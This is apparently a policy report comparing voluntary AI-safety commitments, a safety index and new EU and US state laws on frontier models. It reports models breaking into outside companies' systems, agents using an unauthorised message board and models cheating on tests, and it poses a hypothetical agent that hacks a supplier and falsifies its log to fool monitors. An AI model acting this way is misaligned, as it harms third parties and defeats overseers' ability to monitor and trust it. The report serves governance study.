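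In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the scope of the commitments changed between the first two rounds. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader had no obligations under it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The commitments were to last until laws on the same subjects took effect, and they remained in place after the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI.

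At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

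### The Accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. The text fills a single page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

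1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
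4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, hears from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Each layer is supposed to catch failures in the one before. Suppose a classifier misses escape attempts written in an unusual programming language. The internal team might discover this by staging escape attempts, and if the team doesn't think to try that language, the external auditor might. Because the auditor reports to the board committee, a manager who wants to keep a training run on schedule cannot quietly drop the finding.

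The sentence about hacking came after a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Little else in the Accord is as concrete. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will write much of the missing detail themselves. Published summaries mention no deadline, no duty to publish an audit and no level of danger at which a company must stop training. The Accord does state that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

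The Accord's reach is also unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that few companies train frontier models but many deploy them, and that the deployers may or may not adopt the four layers. Some large developers also stayed out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese company is a party.

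Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to "self-police". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials, to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

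The Force has since become more demanding than the Accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This sets a deadline for the third layer, though a developer that misses it may face no penalty. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Huang has resigned from Nvidia. His successor will inherit the company's promise but have no legal duty to keep it.

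### Five tests for a commitment

Five questions help to show how much a promise of this kind is worth:

- Is it specific enough for two honest people to agree on whether the company has kept it?
- Does it have a trigger, meaning an event or date that makes some action due?
- Can outsiders check it?
- Does breaking it cost the company anything?
- If the company kept it fully, would that be enough to prevent the harm?

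The Accord specifies which bodies a company should set up but sets few standards for how good they must be. A developer could claim to have the second, third and fourth layers by naming two engineers as its internal team, hiring a consulting firm for a week and having three outside directors meet once a year. The sentence about hacking is more exact, since a model either has or has not entered someone else's system, but the word "unintended" leaves room for argument. In the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, for example, its staff had told the models to attack but had not intended the attacks to reach real companies.

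No capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards, whereas one would in a safety framework. The closest equivalent is the duty to fix problems that the internal team or the auditor identifies, but a company could take a year to fix them and keep training in the meantime.

Outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor or a board committee if the company names them, but not what the auditor found, because the reports go to the board. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish its conclusions, but another signatory could choose an auditor whose findings stay private.

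Breaking the Accord carries no legal penalty of its own. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which could matter to a firm that wants government contracts. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise.

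The July intrusion suggests what the four layers might achieve if companies kept to them. OpenAI already had monitoring, internal safety staff and a board committee on safety, but no outsider regularly tested the monitoring. When METR and Redwood tested it, they found serious gaps within three weeks. A demanding external audit would probably have improved OpenAI's defences, although it might not have stopped the breach. Even perfect compliance would not limit the speed of development, because a company could satisfy every layer while using each new model to build the next as fast as possible.

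Other commitments have different weaknesses:

| Test | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Rarely; companies "commit generally" to several goals | The duty to publish is; each company chooses its own risk levels | Mostly, but the exemption for safety work leaves room for judgement |
| Trigger? | A new model above a stated level of capability | February 2025 for publication; an intolerable risk for halting | The end of training |
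| Can outsiders check? | Only what companies publish | Publication, yes; the level of risk, hardly | Possibly, if an evaluator sees records of the model's use |
| Cost of breach? | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation |
| Enough if kept? | No; a company could test a dangerous model, report on it and release it | Only if companies set the right levels and measure risk well | No; it has little effect at the present pace of releases |

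The Seoul commitments are the strongest on paper because they include a duty to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that several of the largest signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Sabina Nong, who led the index's evidence collection, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had made its pledge depend on what competitors did, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which made no exception for cases where rivals are careless.

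The deadline for publishing a framework was easier to check, and some signatories missed it. Z.ai and Mistral had both promised to publish a full framework by February 2025. According to the index, Z.ai still had not published one in the summer of 2026. The index also recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each said they would support a pause or slowdown under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute objected that none of them had defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without a defined trigger, these were statements of intent that no later conduct could have broken.

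### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The evidence ended on 31 December 2024, so the scores don't reflect anything companies have done since.

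The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. OpenAI and Anthropic differed by only one indicator out of 30, so the order at the top means little. The difference between earlier and later signatories is more informative. The first seven averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45, although both groups had had at least 15 months to act.

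Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the promise most relevant to theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The study gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the individual results support the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Amazon and Google scored above zero but below those three, so they must have met one each. Together, the companies met 8 indicators out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

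Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92 per cent. That figure includes the half of the companies that made no such models and had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

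Much of the difficulty came from the vague wording of the promises, which left a good deal to the scorers' judgement. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. Random answers in the same proportions would have matched about half the time, because a little over half of the final scores were positive. The scorers also gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

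### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes its index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and used 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded each company in each area, based on public material up to 3 June 2026 and answers to a survey. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

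The safety framework grades in the table measure how well a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs its risks. Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of highly capable AI.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 (history) | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
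| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | No |

The reviewers criticised the leading frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. They could not identify anyone at Google DeepMind who could stop a release without senior executives' consent. They found nothing at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a release decision. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but still received a D-, mainly because Chinese regulation already imposes some duties on them.

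Companies' plans for keeping control of advanced AI were already rated weak in the winter 2025 edition, when every company received a D or an F in that area (Fortune, 2025). The fall in overall grades is harder to interpret. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the editions, so OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may partly reflect those additions. Individual reviewers' grades are also confidential, so readers cannot tell whether all seven saw a decline or a few saw a steep one.

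The grades also reflect the institute's own views. One indicator records whether a company answered its survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company with excellent safeguards could lose marks on both. This probably makes little difference to the companies' ranking, since those that ignored the survey also did badly on safeguards, but it is a reason not to treat the index as a neutral audit.

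NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the index did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral publishes its weights, so it cannot monitor everyone who uses its models, and its objection is fair for some of the indicators. But a company with open weights can still test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers, and the three Chinese companies in the index, which also release open models, all ranked above Mistral. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without receiving an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did answer, which let them fill gaps in the public record.

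### What public documents cannot show

Both studies mostly measure what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the index depends largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. A developer with strong security would score badly if it published little, even though it might have good reason to keep the details from thieves. A developer would also score well for publishing a good procedure it didn't follow, as long as nobody noticed.

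The summer's incidents show how much this method can miss. Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems as early as April, but Anthropic did not discover this until July. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board. None of this was public on 3 June, when the index stopped collecting evidence, so the reviewers could not take it into account. Even a truthful and complete survey answer from Anthropic would have left out the access by its models, which it had not yet discovered.

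Documents also cannot show what a promise changed. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangers before July 2023, so some of the points they earned may be for things they would have done anyway. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to compare the companies' conduct before and after signing, or compare it with that of similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, about six months after making a promise, what they did because of it.

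Tests of the models themselves can rank companies differently from the July index. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of how models behave as agents, which the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated for a better score in 0.8 per cent of trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The Google model cheated more often than xAI's, although Google DeepMind had a C in the index and xAI an F.

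The comparison isn't entirely fair to Google, because Flash is its smaller and cheaper line. Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon did best of all at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. Still, a company's paperwork evidently does not predict how each of its models will behave. Behavioural tests also have limits. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and the tests don't measure whether a board would stop a dangerous release.

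### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

The Accord was easy for the companies to sign because it did not require any of them to fall behind. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach, even though the heads of several leading developers say they want one. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump among the obstacles. In September Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and slower growth could make those shares less attractive to investors.

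Competition can defeat an agreement even when everyone would benefit from it. In a simple hypothetical case, two developers each value a joint slowdown at 10. If both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each would rather slow down together than win the race. But if a developer thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is p, slowing down yields 10p on average and racing yields 8p + 4(1 − p). Slowing down is better only if p is greater than two-thirds. Two companies that sincerely want to slow down will therefore both race if each thinks the chance that the other will slow down is less than two-thirds.

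Mistrust matters less if a company can find out early that its rival is cheating. Suppose embedded evaluators would reveal cheating soon enough for the waiting company to resume work, raising the value of waiting alone from 0 to 3. The company would then need to be only one-third confident that its rival will also wait. But if overtaking a waiting rival were worth 12, more than a joint slowdown, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the company would wait only if it faced a penalty for racing.

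The numbers in this example are invented, but developers have real reasons to doubt each other. Each has seen others revise their pledges, and a company can speed up in ways its rivals cannot see, such as giving more computing power to automated research. Tegmark told Krishan that people at the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and that only binding standards for everyone could work. The example supports him if winning is worth more than a joint slowdown, but otherwise better verification might be enough.

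### The antitrust problem

Even if companies trusted each other enough to make an agreement, it could violate US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may postpone its next model on its own, but an agreement among rivals to postpone their models could leave customers with worse products than competition would have given them.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made this argument in a lawsuit filed in northern California on 18 September 2026. They accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, of illegally agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated mainly through their public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees'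 July statement as an earlier sign of coordination. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs object to private agreements among rival companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own initiative or asking Congress or the White House for rules. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also considers private agreements dangerous because they would leave safety to self-interested companies.

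Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement. None of the executives named a speed or a date when they endorsed the essay, and the delays that followed differed in length and purpose. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies later adopted the same waiting period after a private meeting. Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's regular standard-setting meetings may raise antitrust concerns for this reason.

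Good motives might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that an industry cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers could reply that a shared safety standard improves their products, and courts are more open to that argument. An agreement to release models later would be harder to defend. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage suffered, so company lawyers have good reason to be cautious.

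### What government clearance would change

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, "or at least enable" them. Officials would not need to attend, but he wanted them to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before it began (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying its own training, but a common speed limit requires an agreement between companies.

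An antitrust waiver from Congress could protect developers more than one from the Justice Department. The department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption that also covers private lawsuits. Developers could then agree on a 60-day waiting period, exchange the planned dates of training runs through an independent body, and decide together what to do about a company that cheats. At present, their lawyers would probably advise against all three.

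Clearance would not make anyone accept such terms. The companies would still compete for customers and investors, and an American waiver would not bind a Chinese developer or protect anyone from European competition law. The waiver would also create a risk that a group of leading companies could use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. A narrow waiver could reduce that risk by allowing discussion of waiting periods and safeguards but not of prices, customers or product features.

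Companies can do a good deal of safety work together without an antitrust waiver, and some already do so through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. Its members can also compare testing methods, warn one another about new jailbreaks and describe dangerous behaviour they have seen in their models. These exchanges carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement on the pace of development, because each company still decides for itself what to build and when to release it.

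The forum's six members were the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write policies and the most public attention. At the end of 2024, the forum included Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the Accord, but not xAI or Nvidia, which have since signed it. A technical standard agreed in either group would therefore leave out some companies in the other.

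## What the law already requires

Developers must follow the law whether or not they join the Accord or the Frontier Model Forum. At the end of 2026, the main laws in force are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three state laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they have published, and report certain incidents. The AI Act goes further by directly requiring testing and letting the European Commission take a model off the market.

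| Law | Applies to | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that place general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
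| New York RAISE Act | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
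| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state recognition as AI verifiers | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Loss of recognition |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion of them.

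### The European rules

The AI Act applies to companies outside the Union if they offer their models there. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add other models. Under Article 55 the company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

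These duties are broad, so the Commission had experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and normally brings in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only that chapter. But a company that hasn't signed still has to obey the Act and must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code therefore has more legal weight than the Accord, which is also voluntary.

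### Three similar state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers both misuse and loss of control. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording.

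A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under the law, giving a model to any third party to use is a release, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected partners for defensive work therefore probably counted as a release.

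SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager able to investigate. If a dismissed employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The act itself does not protect an employee who reports a concern only to a journalist. It also does not protect outside evaluators, because legislators removed contractors from these provisions late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis.

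Developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about a new model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in the California and New York acts apply only to large developers, so a small company with a very capable model could ignore the reporting duty without risking a fine under either act.

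Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Some differences remain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of its approach. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and must pay a share of the new office's costs.

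Illinois added the most important new duty when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on the premises and forbid it to copy them or take notes. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

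The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That is partly right, because the auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail and so could discover that the team responsible for monitoring has no authority to stop a run. But the report mainly covers whether the company has "substantially complied", and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its own policy has the same limitation.

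Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard. The second view seems closer to the truth for a large developer, which can write one framework for all three states and apply the shortest reporting deadline everywhere.

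The state fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, which legislators cut from $10 million. That is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. By contrast, a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million under the European Act. The state penalties apply to each violation, so repeated failures could cost more, but a developer worried mainly about money would have little reason to delay a valuable model. Developers may worry more about bad publicity and losing government contracts.

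All four laws also use computing power to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. Suppose a company uses distillation to give a model trained with only 10²⁵ operations most of the abilities of a much larger one. The state definitions count the computing used for the model and for any earlier model the company modified, but they don't mention computing used for a separate model that supplied the training answers. The new model would therefore probably fall outside all three state laws. The European Commission could still designate it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions.

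### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

California considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them every year, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The final act omits them. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom instead signed two laws that regulate AI auditors.

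SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary.

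A developer might still want an audit, because SB 813 makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. The developer could tell the court that a recognised verifier had examined its safeguards, and the injured person could reply that the verifier never looked at the one that failed.

AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the same agency from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules against conflicts of interest, including a ban on auditors seeking a job with a company while auditing it, and a way for people to report misconduct. The law does not require developers to have an audit. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, starting a year before registration becomes compulsory in California.

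### The federal order on testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before public release. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that the examination can last up to a month. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks as part of the examination. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form and as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

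Under the order, developers choose whether to take part. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to impose duties on private companies. A developer that released a model without offering it for testing would not violate the order, but it might hesitate to do so if it wanted federal contracts or feared that officials would use other powers.

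The government can also impose export controls, which are compulsory, unlike the testing arrangement. It did so ten days after Trump signed the order, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. But Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to dealing with an unsafe model. They would do nothing about a model that endangered people while running inside an American company with an entirely American staff.

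### Promises and legal duties compared

The next table compares developers' promised measures with the duties in each law. "Through the framework" means the law requires the company to describe its practice and follow that description.

| Measure | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | June executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
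| Published or filed safety framework | Yes, for signatories of the Code | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| Tests before release | Yes | Through the framework | Through the framework | Through the framework, from 2028 | No | Voluntary |
| Assessment of internal use | Partly; unclear for models never released | Through the framework, with summaries for the state | As in California | As in California, with the framework from 2028 | No | No |
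| Incident reports | Yes; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes; 15 days | Yes; 72 hours | Yes; 72 hours | No | No |
| Outside audit | No general audit; the Code normally expects outside evaluation | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No; rules for auditors only | No |
| Waiting period | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Power to block a model | Yes; the Commission can restrict or withdraw it | No | No, apart from the filing requirement | No | No | No |

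No law requires a waiting period, so Anthropic's 14-day rule, its delay in pretraining and OpenAI's pauses all go beyond every legal duty in the table. METR's position at Anthropic also gives outsiders more access than any of these laws does. An Illinois auditor will see what it needs to check compliance, but METR's staff can follow up a worrying remark from a colleague even if it is unrelated to compliance.

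The Accord's external auditor is supposed to assess whether the safety controls work. That assessment is more ambitious than Illinois's compliance check and is due a year earlier. But the Accord's auditor reports to the company's board, while Illinois requires the company to publish a redacted report.

The laws go furthest beyond the companies' promises in two areas, honesty and incident reporting. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they set incident-reporting deadlines, which the Accord lacks. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. All these duties apply even to companies that have made few promises or broken the ones they made.

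Large developers have a great deal of freedom over how often and how deeply they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Their frameworks must describe how they assess such risks, so they cannot ignore the subject. Developers must also send the state "a summary of any assessment" of these risks, normally every three months, but the word "any" means this duty applies only if they have done an assessment. The summaries are confidential, although California legislators had earlier planned to make these assessments public.

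### When a model breaks into another company

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into a supplier's network. The agent was doing internal research at the time. It copied customer files and caused $5 million in damage, but nobody was hurt.

None of the three state laws requires the developer to report this. They require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which has four possible forms:

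- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

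The break-in does not fit any of these, because five million dollars in damage is half of one per cent of the amount needed for a catastrophe, and the agent did not deceive anyone.

The answer may change if the agent also falsified its own activity log so that the monitors would not notice the intrusion. It then used deception against its developer outside a test, and the remaining question is whether this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first. If it concludes that the fourth definition applies, it has these deadlines:

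| Law | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March, 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 4 March, 72 hours after the company has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 4 March, on the same test |
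| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 6 March if this is a serious cybersecurity breach; 16 March if it is serious harm to property |
| The other California laws and the executive order | Nobody | None |

The New York and Illinois deadlines give the company less time to wait for a full investigation. If engineers see the false log and the matching intrusion on 1 March, the company probably has grounds for a reasonable belief that day, even if it does not yet know why the agent acted that way. If the company discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require it to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

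In Europe, the result depends more on whether the Act applies than on deception. The Act applies if the developer already sells the model in the Union, and an intrusion that causes serious harm can then be reportable without any deception. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the model has never left the company. The Act's obligations generally begin when a company places a model on the market, and its preamble excludes purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Copying customer files might affect the customers' rights, so the developer could not safely assume that it had nothing to report.

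None of these reporting rules requires the developer to tell the supplier. A government office could learn of the intrusion within three days while the supplier, whose network was damaged, still knew nothing. The supplier may have duties to its own customers under data-protection law, but it cannot carry them out until it learns of the breach. A developer that wants to prevent further harm would have to contact the supplier without waiting for a legal order.

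The Medicare breach shows how much these definitions leave out. After documenting the breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to write to the Australian agency, far longer than any of the state deadlines. But the data were aggregate figures and nobody was injured, so SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to anyone unless the agent had deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

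A swarm of agents could make even the financial threshold hard to apply. If agents from one training run attacked 20 companies and caused $60 million in damage at each, the total would be $1.2 billion. Whether this was legally a catastrophe would depend on whether the attacks counted as one incident or 20. Their shared cause favours counting them as one, especially if the agents coordinated, but the definitions in the acts don't settle the question.

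### A law that makes companies obey themselves

The state laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer in California must comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not. Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing every model for cyberattack skills before extensive internal use. If it skips a test, it has broken the law, even though legislators did not require that particular test.

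This arrangement suits a field in which the methods change every few months and legislators know less than the developers. But it also gives a company a reason to promise little, since a promise to test models "when appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and the act would not have forbidden the change.

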